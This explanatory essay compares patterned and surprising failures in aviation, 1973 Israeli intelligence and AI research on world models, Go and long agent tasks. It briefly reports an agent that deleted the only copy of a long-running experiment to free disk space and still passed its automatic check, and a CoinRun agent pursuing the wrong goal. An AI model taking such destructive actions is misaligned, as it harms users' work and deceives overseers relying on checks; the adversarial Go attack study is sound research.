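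Continuing also takes away the time pilots need to reconsider. A crew struggling to slow an aircraft has little attention left to consider whether the landing will work. The pilots of American Airlines Flight 1420 continued towards Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999 as a thunderstorm reached the airport. They had been awake for more than 16 hours. In the rush they forgot to arm the spoilers. The aircraft ran off the runway, and 11 people died, including the captain.

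### Is there only one kind of failure?

Berman and Dismukes conclude that almost all experienced pilots in these situations would have been vulnerable to similar errors. Whether a crew errs depends, in their words, on a "somewhat random interaction of factors" at least as much as on the pilots. If they are right, accidents happen when the small variations always present in skilled performance coincide with a bad combination of circumstances, and no special kind of breakdown is needed to explain them. That would put the distinction between random and surprising failures in doubt.

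An accident at Bradley airport in Connecticut in 1995 illustrates their view. A window in the control tower broke during a storm, and the tower closed. Air pressure was changing fast, but the crew received no update for their altimeter. They had also set it 70 feet wrong, which brought its total error to 170 feet. The autopilot could let the aircraft sink another 130 feet in turbulence, and the aircraft hit trees 310 feet below the height at which it should have levelled off. Removing any one of these problems might have prevented the accident.

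Such combinations are rare on any one flight, but airlines make a great many flights. Suppose an accident requires four independent circumstances, each present on one flight in 20. All four will coincide on one flight in 160,000, or about 62 times in a year with ten million flights.

However, the same studies suggest that the crews' decisions were much less random than the accidents. Dismukes and colleagues cite research showing that other crews quite often flew through storm cells on approach. They also cite data on 16,000 flights, of which more than 1 per cent arrived too high or too fast, continued an unstable approach and landed outside normal limits. If many crews respond to a high, fast arrival by pressing on, their error is a patterned failure, and chance determines which of these approaches ends in an accident.

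A single accident can therefore contain both kinds of error. Forgetting the spoilers at Little Rock was a lapse, while continuing into the storm looks patterned. The two errors were linked, because continuing created the workload under which the pilots forgot. Dismukes and colleagues are right that whole accidents can't be sorted neatly into two kinds, but their evidence doesn't show that all the errors within them are of one kind.

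Their claim that other crews were vulnerable is also hard to test, because they don't say how vulnerable. A crew that would press on one time in 1,000 and one that would do so half the time are both vulnerable. Dismukes and colleagues admit that they have no data on how many pilots would have responded adequately to the rare situations, and little on whether the accident crews behaved typically. They also studied only accidents, so they couldn't compare these crews with others who met the same conditions and turned back. Putting many crews through the Burbank approach in a simulator, without telling them the purpose, would answer the question much better.

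### Situational and fundamental surprise

Even if the error at Burbank was patterned, it shouldn't have surprised everyone. An analyst who knew how often crews pressed on would have expected one to crash eventually. The captain was surprised by his speed, but he knew that an aircraft can run off a runway, so the accident gave him no reason to rethink his whole idea of flying.

The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir called this sort of event a situational surprise and contrasted it with a fundamental surprise, which refutes people's basic beliefs about themselves and their world. He illustrated the difference with a story, probably invented, that Woods and colleagues retell. In it, the lexicographer Noah Webster came home early and found his wife in the arms of a servant. She said he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him.

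Mrs Webster had always known that her husband might catch her. She just didn't know when he would return, and she could have posted a lookout. No single fact would have prepared Mr Webster, because his whole map of the marriage was wrong. He couldn't have posted a lookout, since he didn't know there was anything to look for.

People are tempted to treat a fundamental surprise as a situational one because doing so is less painful. Mr Webster, for example, could have blamed the servant. In Lanir's terms, the US nuclear industry did something similar after Three Mile Island. The accident had shown that small faults could combine with operators' misunderstandings, but Woods and colleagues argue that the industry drifted back towards narrow technical fixes.

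### October 1973

At 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence was highly regarded and had watched both armies prepare for weeks, but it considered war unlikely until that morning. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

The analysts relied on two assumptions, which Israelis later called "the Concept". Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Both assumptions had some basis. The first reflected what Egypt's leaders had been thinking, according to an excellent source close to them. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons. His forces would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land that his anti-aircraft missiles could protect. Like the pharmacist's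 map, the Israeli one had been right but was now out of date.

A false alarm then seemed to confirm it. In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing for war. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, said an attack was unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat seriously enough to put forces on alert. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose.

More warnings arrived that autumn.

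| Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Syria massed troops and guns near the Golan Heights in September. | Analysts thought Syria feared an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down about a dozen of its aircraft on 13 September. |
| King Hussein of Jordan secretly met the prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September and spoke of Syrian preparations. | Analysts doubted that Syria would fight without Egypt. |
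| Egypt moved large forces up to the canal. | Egypt had announced an exercise, as it had in earlier years. |
| On 1 and 3 October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack. | His superior didn't pass his papers on. |
| On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. | Analysts were troubled, but suggested a quarrel with the Arabs or a fear that Israel would strike first. |

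Hussein's warning may have been weaker than it looks in a table. Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute what he told Meir. The first Israeli accounts, which appeared 20 years later, said he explicitly warned her that Egypt and Syria were about to attack.

On 5 October, military intelligence circulated a paper that described the Egyptian deployment in detail and acknowledged that it looked offensive. Military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low because it saw no sign that Egypt had changed its view of the balance of forces. Analysts were thus using the Concept to judge the evidence that should have tested it. That night the source in Egypt warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. The government started to call up its reserves, but it expected the attack at about 6 p.m., and the attack came earlier.

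Each explanation was plausible on its own. Suppose each of the five warnings was three times as likely if Egypt and Syria were planning a war as if they weren't, and an analyst first put the chance of war at 2 per cent. Combining the warnings would multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, and raise the chance to about 83 per cent. An analyst who explained away each warning before looking at the next would still be at 2 per cent. The 83 per cent is too high, because the warnings weren't independent. An exercise would explain both the troops at the canal and the officer's suspicions about them. But it was much harder for an exercise to explain the evacuation of Soviet families, which could have led analysts to reconsider the other warnings.

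An institution can also filter the evidence before any analyst sees it. In his 1976 article *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, the historian Avi Shlaim describes how an organisation adopts a policy, prefers the reports and reporters that favour it, and then receives more favourable reports. Siman-Tov's superior did this on a small scale. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira did worse by leaving special listening devices in Egypt switched off for most of the week, while Elazar and the defence minister believed they were on and had picked up nothing.

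Fixation is only part of the explanation, since Egypt and Syria were trying to deceive Israel. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* counts 1973 as a success for their deception as well as a failure of Israeli intelligence. Repeated military exercises help an attacker because the defender's innocent explanation is correct every time but the last. Pilots and pharmacists don't face an opponent who is trying to deceive them, so 1973 is an imperfect guide to their failures.

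Lanir regarded 1973 as a fundamental surprise for Israel, which Shapira explains in *Early Warning Revisited* as Lanir's view that Israel was wrong about more than the time and place of the attack. Israelis had believed that their victory in 1967 and their air force would deter any serious assault, and a limited war for political ends didn't fit that belief. A better lookout on the canal would have told them when the attack was coming, but they already had good photographs of the area.

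### Are such failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and leaders often ignore good warnings because acting on them has serious drawbacks. He also thought most reforms replace one kind of error with another. An official devil's advocate, for example, may make analysts more careful for a while, but people stop listening to someone whose job is to disagree. Lowering the threshold for an alert produces false alarms, which make people ignore the next alert.

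The rarity of war makes this trade-off severe. Suppose an enemy prepares an attack in one week out of 500. A warning system detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other weeks. Over 500 weeks, it will give about 25 false alarms and probably one true one, so each alarm has only a 3 or 4 per cent chance of being real. A government that mobilised every time would exhaust its army and budget. If it waited for stronger evidence, it would sometimes mobilise too late.

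The historical record seems to support Betts. *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, describes the success of surprise attacks at the start of twentieth-century wars as complete. But that record leaves out attacks that never happened because the victim was ready. Historians can't count these successes of warning the way they count its failures. If Elazar's alert in the spring of 1973 had deterred Egypt, for example, it would have looked exactly like a false alarm.

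Betts's argument also doesn't show that any particular failure was inevitable. Some patients will die in any hospital, but a doctor may still have killed one of them through carelessness. Somebody could have passed on Siman-Tov's papers in 1973. In *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, Bar (2025) agrees that states can't avoid surprise entirely and concludes that they should also prepare to recover from it, which is useful advice whether or not the 1973 failure was avoidable.

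### How knowing the result changes the judgment

Anyone who reads the table of warnings today already knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of four other groups that a different ending had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

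| Ending | Estimate by people who knew no ending | Estimate by people who read that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every ending seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to those who thought it had happened. The bias remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

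Hindsight bias affects how foreseeable people think a result was, while outcome bias affects how good they think the decision was. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 with the heart operation experiment that Aiyer and colleagues later repeated.

Professionals have the same bias about their own field. Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

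Both biases can distort the study of surprising failures, in opposite directions. Hindsight makes a failure look less surprising than it was, because the warnings now seem obvious. But a bad outcome makes an ordinary decision look like a serious error, so people may mistake bad luck for a failure of skill.

### Local rationality

Accident researchers try to correct for hindsight by assuming that people did what seemed sensible given their knowledge, their goals and what they were attending to. Woods and Cook call this "local rationality". It develops the economist Herbert Simon's idea that human rationality is limited. Nobody can consider every fact that might matter, so people apply part of what they know to part of what they see.

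Woods and Cook apply it to a crash at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. A captain tried to take off in freezing rain with ice on his wings, which looks reckless. Earlier, he had wanted to leave some passengers behind and carry enough fuel to fly direct. His airline overruled him, so he had to refuel at Dryden. The aircraft's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport couldn't restart the engines, so he had to keep one running, and the rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. If he had refused to take off, he would have stranded a full aircraft and might have faced sanctions. He still made the wrong choice, but his reasons are understandable, and another captain might have had the same ones.

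The principle can excuse too much, and an analyst can invent a false map for any failure. The principle works best as an instruction to look for evidence of what people knew. The neutral observer criterion adds a check, because captains who haven't heard about the crash can say what they would have done at Dryden.

### Who was surprised, and how to know

The October 1973 attack surprised Zeira and the people who relied on him, but not the Egyptian and Syrian commanders. Siman-Tov had said that an attack might be coming, and Elazar had raised the regular army's alert level on 5 October, though he hadn't called up the reserves. "Israel was surprised" fairly summarises how the government behaved, but it doesn't describe well what individual Israelis believed.

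Shapira uses Efraim Kam's scheme, which separates three parts of a surprise: the gap between what the victim expected and what happened, the lack of preparation for it, and the inability to respond well. People's preparations can reveal what they expected more reliably than their later memories. Elazar's alert shows that he took some risk of war seriously, and his failure to mobilise earlier gives a rough idea of how seriously he took it.

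Memories recorded after a failure can't establish that it was unexpected. A useful record would date from before the event and give a probability for a definite outcome, such as "Egypt will cross the canal by 31 October". "War is unlikely" could mean anything from 1 to 40 per cent. The record should include estimates from everyone in the trade who had the same information, and list dissenters separately, because an average would hide someone like Siman-Tov.

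One forecast isn't enough to judge a forecaster. Events that she puts at 2 per cent should happen about once in 50 forecasts, and the attack might have been that one. If ten out of 100 such events happen, something is wrong with her picture of the world.

The same method could show how surprising the error at Burbank was. Before any crew entered the simulator, flying instructors would write down how many of the 50 crews they expected to continue the landing. If 30 crews continued, that would show a patterned failure. It would also show that the failure surprised informed people if the instructors had predicted three, but not if they had predicted 30.

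A fundamental surprise is harder to record, since nobody forecasts an event they haven't thought of. Asking pharmacists how often they would miss a doubled concentration would prompt many of them to check their labels. Researchers could instead ask people to list, without prompting, the ways their work could go wrong, and later check whether anyone had listed the actual failure. Berman and Dismukes recommend that crews ask similar questions before an approach: what if our assumptions are wrong, how will we know, and will we know in time? An investigator could learn from the answers what the crew expected, and the answers might also help the crew notice when it was wrong.

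## Capable AI systems that fail in familiar-looking situations

A researcher can restart an AI system on the same case a thousand times, change one detail, and examine its internal activations as it runs. She can therefore test directly whether a failure recurs, and sometimes whether a mistaken internal representation of the situation caused it. The Burbank crew could not repeat the same approach without remembering the first one.

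Most of the systems in this section are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers gradually to improve the network's output. Many of the systems are transformers, the kind of network used in chatbots, and learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. Nobody programs a map into them, so any world model they have must have formed during training.

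### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

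All of these networks nearly always chose a legal next turn, and the shortest-route network produced the shortest possible route on 97 per cent of new trips.

The researchers then wrote a program to draw the street map that a network's routes implied. It kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The wandering network's map still looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers also took correct routes and added random errors at the network's own error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were as frequent as the random ones but followed a different pattern, which an error rate alone would not have shown.

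The researchers also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of trips with a valid route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
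| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The fall to 69 per cent suggests that a single detour was enough to ruin nearly any trip. The shortest-route network's training routes averaged about 38 turns. If the test trips were similar, only about a third of them (1 − 0.99^38) would have included a detour, yet success fell by 30 points. Like the driver whose map showed Mill Lane, this network had an almost perfect record until something forced it off its usual route.

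The wandering network was trained on far more varied trips and performed much better. This fits the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which connect a wide range of goals with an accurate world model. But the same network's routes also produced the impossible streets, and it is hard to see how a network with such an inaccurate map could still perform well when half its turns were detours.

### A good map and a lost position

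Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the wandering network and found that its map was mostly right. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they found a pattern of internal activity from which they could tell, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To look for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a turn and checked which other pattern grew most. It was the pattern for the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of the streets they tested, and the correct pattern was among the top five for 93 per cent.

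A network might contain such patterns without using them, so the researchers changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination and left everything else the same. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network produced, in at least one case, the turn that would finish the trip from the new position.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network then chooses a turn that would be legal there. That turn is often legal at the true position too, because overlapping patterns tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns, and the network can use earlier positions to recover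 the true one.

The signal weakened most when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of situations in ordinary trips but 5.4 per cent in the test that produced the strange map. When the researchers strengthened the signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since a clearer signal of position wouldn't help much if the model had learned the wrong streets.

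A driver with a perfect map can also turn into a wall if she thinks she is one street further along than she is. A single trip wouldn't show whether she was lost or had a false map. Over many trips, though, a driver with a false map would fail at the same street, while a lost driver would fail at various places late in long journeys. The taxi network's failures therefore follow a pattern even though its map isn't wrong. This analysis doesn't rule out a bad map in the shortest-route network, which collapsed after a single detour and may well have had one.

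Other researchers have tried to improve the maps by changing the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next item. These transformers did better than ordinarily trained ones on several benchmarks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained on the Manhattan shortest routes coped better with occasional detours after learning to predict several turns at once.

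In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail because they never form proper world models. In one of his examples, a version of ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. This example doesn't establish his conclusion because, as the taxi analysis shows, a system that breaks a rule may have a good world model and fail to use it. The systems Marcus discussed, such as OpenAI's o3, are well out of date, and the taxi networks are small experimental systems, so neither shows which explanation applies to current chatbots.

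### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. It scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

Kepler could predict orbits very well by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that ellipses can't solve. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets in our solar system and asked it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor.

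They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. When the same program was applied to predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law all five times.

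The result shows that being able to predict positions almost perfectly helped the network very little with forces. The five formulas don't show that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a program that has to find a formula will find one even for badly scattered numbers, and a new sample will give a new formula.

A test with the board game Othello shows more clearly how a network can keep succeeding with an incomplete map. Researchers further trained networks that predicted legal moves to reconstruct the board. When a reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had tested only the next move, so a network could do well without distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves.

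*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's design. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well enough to work out distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how many past positions the network could use. The network learned to continue an ellipse, as Kepler would have done, when it had a long history, and to represent forces when it had a very short one. Both methods can predict an orbit, so accurate predictions wouldn't show which one a network had learned.

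Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the force problem, with only five solar systems, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for their successors.

### The encircled Go programs

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacking program won without playing good Go. It let KataGo build a large loop of stones, then slowly encircled and captured the loop. KataGo generally failed to defend the stones until it was too late.

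Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo's failure is surprising because the program had an outstanding record and most human players would have seen the danger. The failure also follows a pattern, since a person can produce it on demand.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. If both sides misjudge loops, neither is likely to attack one, so millions of games can pass without exposing the error. A second opinion from a colleague who relies on the same wrong information can miss a mistake for the same reason.

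Later versions resisted the original attack but not new forms of it. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers trained the program against a series of new attackers | 81% |
| Researchers replaced the network with one of a different design | 78% |

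Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on encirclement. The defences seem to have taught the programs about particular attacks without correcting the underlying weakness, much as the chess specialists in the Einstellung experiments learned an exception and then misapplied it. These results are for programs from 2024 and earlier.

### A wrong goal with a good map

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards.

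In training, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end of the level, so no one could tell from the agent's record which of the two it had learned to do. Russell's chicken was in a similar position, because it was equally likely to be fed whatever the farmer planned. Unlike the chicken, though, the agent could fail without having a false belief about the world.

A taxi driver might take the same passenger to the station every morning for a year. One day she asks for the hospital, and he takes the fastest route to the station. He already knows where both places are, so a better map wouldn't help him. His mistake is heading for the wrong place, which he reaches easily, whereas a driver with a false map would fail to reach the place he was heading for.

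A false belief that coins are always on the right is a poor explanation of why the CoinRun agent ran past a coin in plain view. It is harder to rule out that the agent had no goal in any rich sense and had merely learned a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank considerably when they placed the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels. This is good evidence about the cause, and it takes much less work than moving the coin in every level. CoinRun agents are tiny by today's standards, so they illustrate this kind of failure but don't show how common it is in current systems.

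### Do AI errors repeat?

Three studies use different kinds of repetition to examine whether the errors of more general systems are random or patterned. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gave many systems the same case. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Alexander Hägele and colleagues, 2026) gave the same system the same case many times. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave the same system new tasks that shared a suspected cause of failure.

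| Study | Stays the same | Changes | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The case | The system | Current, but mostly fast ones that don't reason at length |
| Hägele and colleagues | The case and the system | The run | From 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues | The system and the suspected cause | The rest of the task | A mixture, including several from mid-2026 |

Li and colleagues tested AI systems on 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and similar settings. In each situation, a system had to choose the next action from a list. Separately, it answered factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked. Seventeen of the systems were fast ones that score the options in a single pass. The study compared them with OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. The six most accurate systems answered every factual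 question correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of the situations where they chose a wrong action.

These errors were concentrated in certain situations. Among the 14 fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time, 56 per cent of the errors made with all the facts right occurred in situations where at least seven systems failed in that way. When the researchers shuffled each system's errors among similar situations to estimate what chance would produce, the figure was 16 per cent. All 14 systems failed with all the facts right in the same 141 situations. If each system had failed at random in half of all the situations, all 14 would have failed together in only about one.

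Six of the 14 systems, however, either are the model Qwen3.8-27B or are built on it, so some of the agreement may come from errors that related systems share. The answer key could also be wrong, which would make good systems appear to fail together. Li and colleagues used the simulators to replay actions marked wrong and found that between 5 and 42 per cent of them, depending on the system and simulator, were as good as the listed answer. GPT-6.1 gave the listed answer in 40 per cent of the 141 situations, which partly supports the key, but some of the 141 may still be errors in the test.

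The researchers tested why a system with the right facts acts wrongly, using 1,200 situations with a short list of rules, where the system had to apply the first rule that fitted. JEV, a commercial system, chose correctly every time when given only the relevant facts. When it had to find them in a history of events, it was right 79 per cent of the time, though it still answered nearly all the factual questions correctly. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that fitted and applied a later one that also fitted. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that was irrelevant to the rules. Adding JEV's own factual answers to the history raised its score to 97 per cent. In these patterned failures, the system did not bring together facts it knew. The pharmacist's problem was different, because reading her own belief about the concentration back to her would not have helped.

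Hägele and colleagues found a good deal of randomness in the errors of reasoning models. They measured "incoherence", the share of a system's error that comes from noise:

incoherence = noise² / (bias² + noise²)

By this measure, the error of the pharmacy technician who always poured too much is 11 per cent incoherent, compared with 100 per cent for her colleague, who missed in both directions. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so the specific figures are out of date.

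A system's score on this measure can rise without the system becoming more erratic. If the first technician corrected her aim, her incoherence would rise from 11 to 100 per cent, though her pours would vary no more than before. A system whose bias shrinks faster than its noise will therefore score as more incoherent even as it improves.

The results of these two studies are compatible. A system that scores a list of options in one pass has little opportunity to vary, and when Li and colleagues reran 2,783 of JEV's decisions five days later, 96.3 per cent were the same. A model that writes pages of reasoning can reason differently each time. An agent that fails half the time on one type of case would also look erratic across repeated runs, but its failures would show a pattern across different types of case. GPT-6.1 does reason, and 62 per cent of the errors it made with all the facts right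 were in situations where at least three of the fast systems had failed in the same way.

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing an explanation of a single failure. For example, if an agent worked out a total from a spreadsheet but stopped before saving the report, they would give it a different task that also ends with saving a file, such as a database query, and see whether it stopped early again. They tested 119 explanations this way.

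| Result in the new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 40.3% |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three new tasks, so no verdict | 21.0% |

Most explanations of why an agent failed appear not to predict its next failure, but an error that never recurred wasn't necessarily random. Its real cause may have been a feature of the original task that the new tasks left out. Rerunning the original task would help show whether the error was random. A random error could also be mistaken for a systematic one, because the agent had three attempts at each new task and one repetition of the error was enough to count. An error that occurred at random in 30 per cent of attempts would appear in about 66 per cent of tasks, and would pass the two-thirds test with three tasks about 73 per cent of the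 time. The figure of 16.8 per cent may include some errors like that.

### Failure on long tasks

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple account of why AI agents fail on long tasks. He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, so its success rate has a half-life:

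chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25 per cent of two-hour tasks. The same calculation applies to a small error rate over many independent steps. Ord suggested a similar cause, that longer tasks contain more subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He said it was unknown whether the model would hold for other sets of tasks.

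Under the half-life model, an agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. METR originally estimated a half-life of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. That gives a prediction of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's figure of 15 minutes for 80 per cent success. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, METR first estimated a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, which gives a prediction of 93 minutes, but METR's figure for 80 per cent success was 27 minutes.

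Patterned failures could explain the gap. Suppose an agent always fails on 15 per cent of tasks, whatever their length, and has a failure rate on the rest that stays constant over time. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it should reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 33 minutes. That is much closer to METR's figure, though it doesn't prove that such a group of tasks exists. The gap could also arise if the agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR's estimates come from a curve fitted to a limited number of tasks, and the uncertainty for Opus 4.5 was very wide.

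In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run and judged each step by what the agent could have known at the time, as the neutral observer criterion requires. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent they never detected the error. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

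Errors therefore come in clusters, which would not happen if every step had the same, independent chance of error. Ord's model could still hold if the first fatal mistake came at a constant rate and the later ones followed from it. The ratio also doesn't prove that each error causes the next. If one run in 20 had 60 per cent of its steps wrong and all the others had 1 per cent, a step would be about 20 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a right one, even if no step affected another. But the annotated runs include many errors that clearly follow from earlier ones.

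Recovery depended more on the task than on the software running the agent. Programming agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them useful feedback, such as an error message. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. Rahman and colleagues also identify runs that failed without any single decisive mistake. Neither a random slip nor one false belief explains these failures well.

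Some runs counted as successes were worse than failures. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task and passed the automatic check. The runs come from a mix of models, including several from the GPT-5 and Claude families, so the exact rates may not apply to the newest systems.

### Forecasts that continued a broken pattern

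An agent can also fail by trusting a pattern after the reason for it has gone. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The agent was asked to forecast whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between 15 October and the end of 2025. The Council had done so every two or three months that year, and the agent put the chance at 95 per cent. A second run gave the same figure, but no amendment came.

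The earlier amendments had led up to an October deadline, which a comprehensive package in September had dealt with. The agent found all this and even wrote in its notes that the package might reduce "the immediate need for further action". It then dismissed the possibility of a pause because a pause would contradict the established pattern. Israeli analysts did something similar in 1973 when they used the Concept to judge the evidence that contradicted it.

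In another case, the agent gave a 25 per cent chance that turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million, because no mayoral election there had done so since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. Like the pharmacist's rule, the agent's estimate relied on conditions that no longer held, but the agent had better warning than she did, because turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

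FutureSearch says it has seen this error more often than the opposite one, but gives no rate. It found the examples by looking through failed forecasts, where it is easy to see in hindsight that a pattern had ended. A few misses at 95 per cent don't prove poor calibration. In a fair test, people who didn't know the results would collect every question in which a long pattern had recently lost its cause, including those where the pattern continued anyway.

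## Why surprising failures are studied, and whether they deserve it

FutureSearch found its agent's weakness by reviewing failed forecasts. Accident boards, hospital reviewers and psychologists often work the same way, and they tend to spend far more time on a puzzling failure than on an ordinary slip. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A slip that happens at a known rate tells an investigator little, while an unexpected failure tells her a lot.
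2. Other people share the wrong map behind the failure, so they will fail in the same way.
3. People can correct the map once someone has found the error in it.
4. The person who holds the map is badly placed to notice the error.

If all four are true, an investigator with time to study only one failure should usually pick a surprising one. That doesn't mean surprising failures deserve most of the study, because slips are much more common.

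### What one failure can tell an investigator

Information theorists measure how unexpected an event is by its surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability someone assigned to the event beforehand. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit. A failure with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

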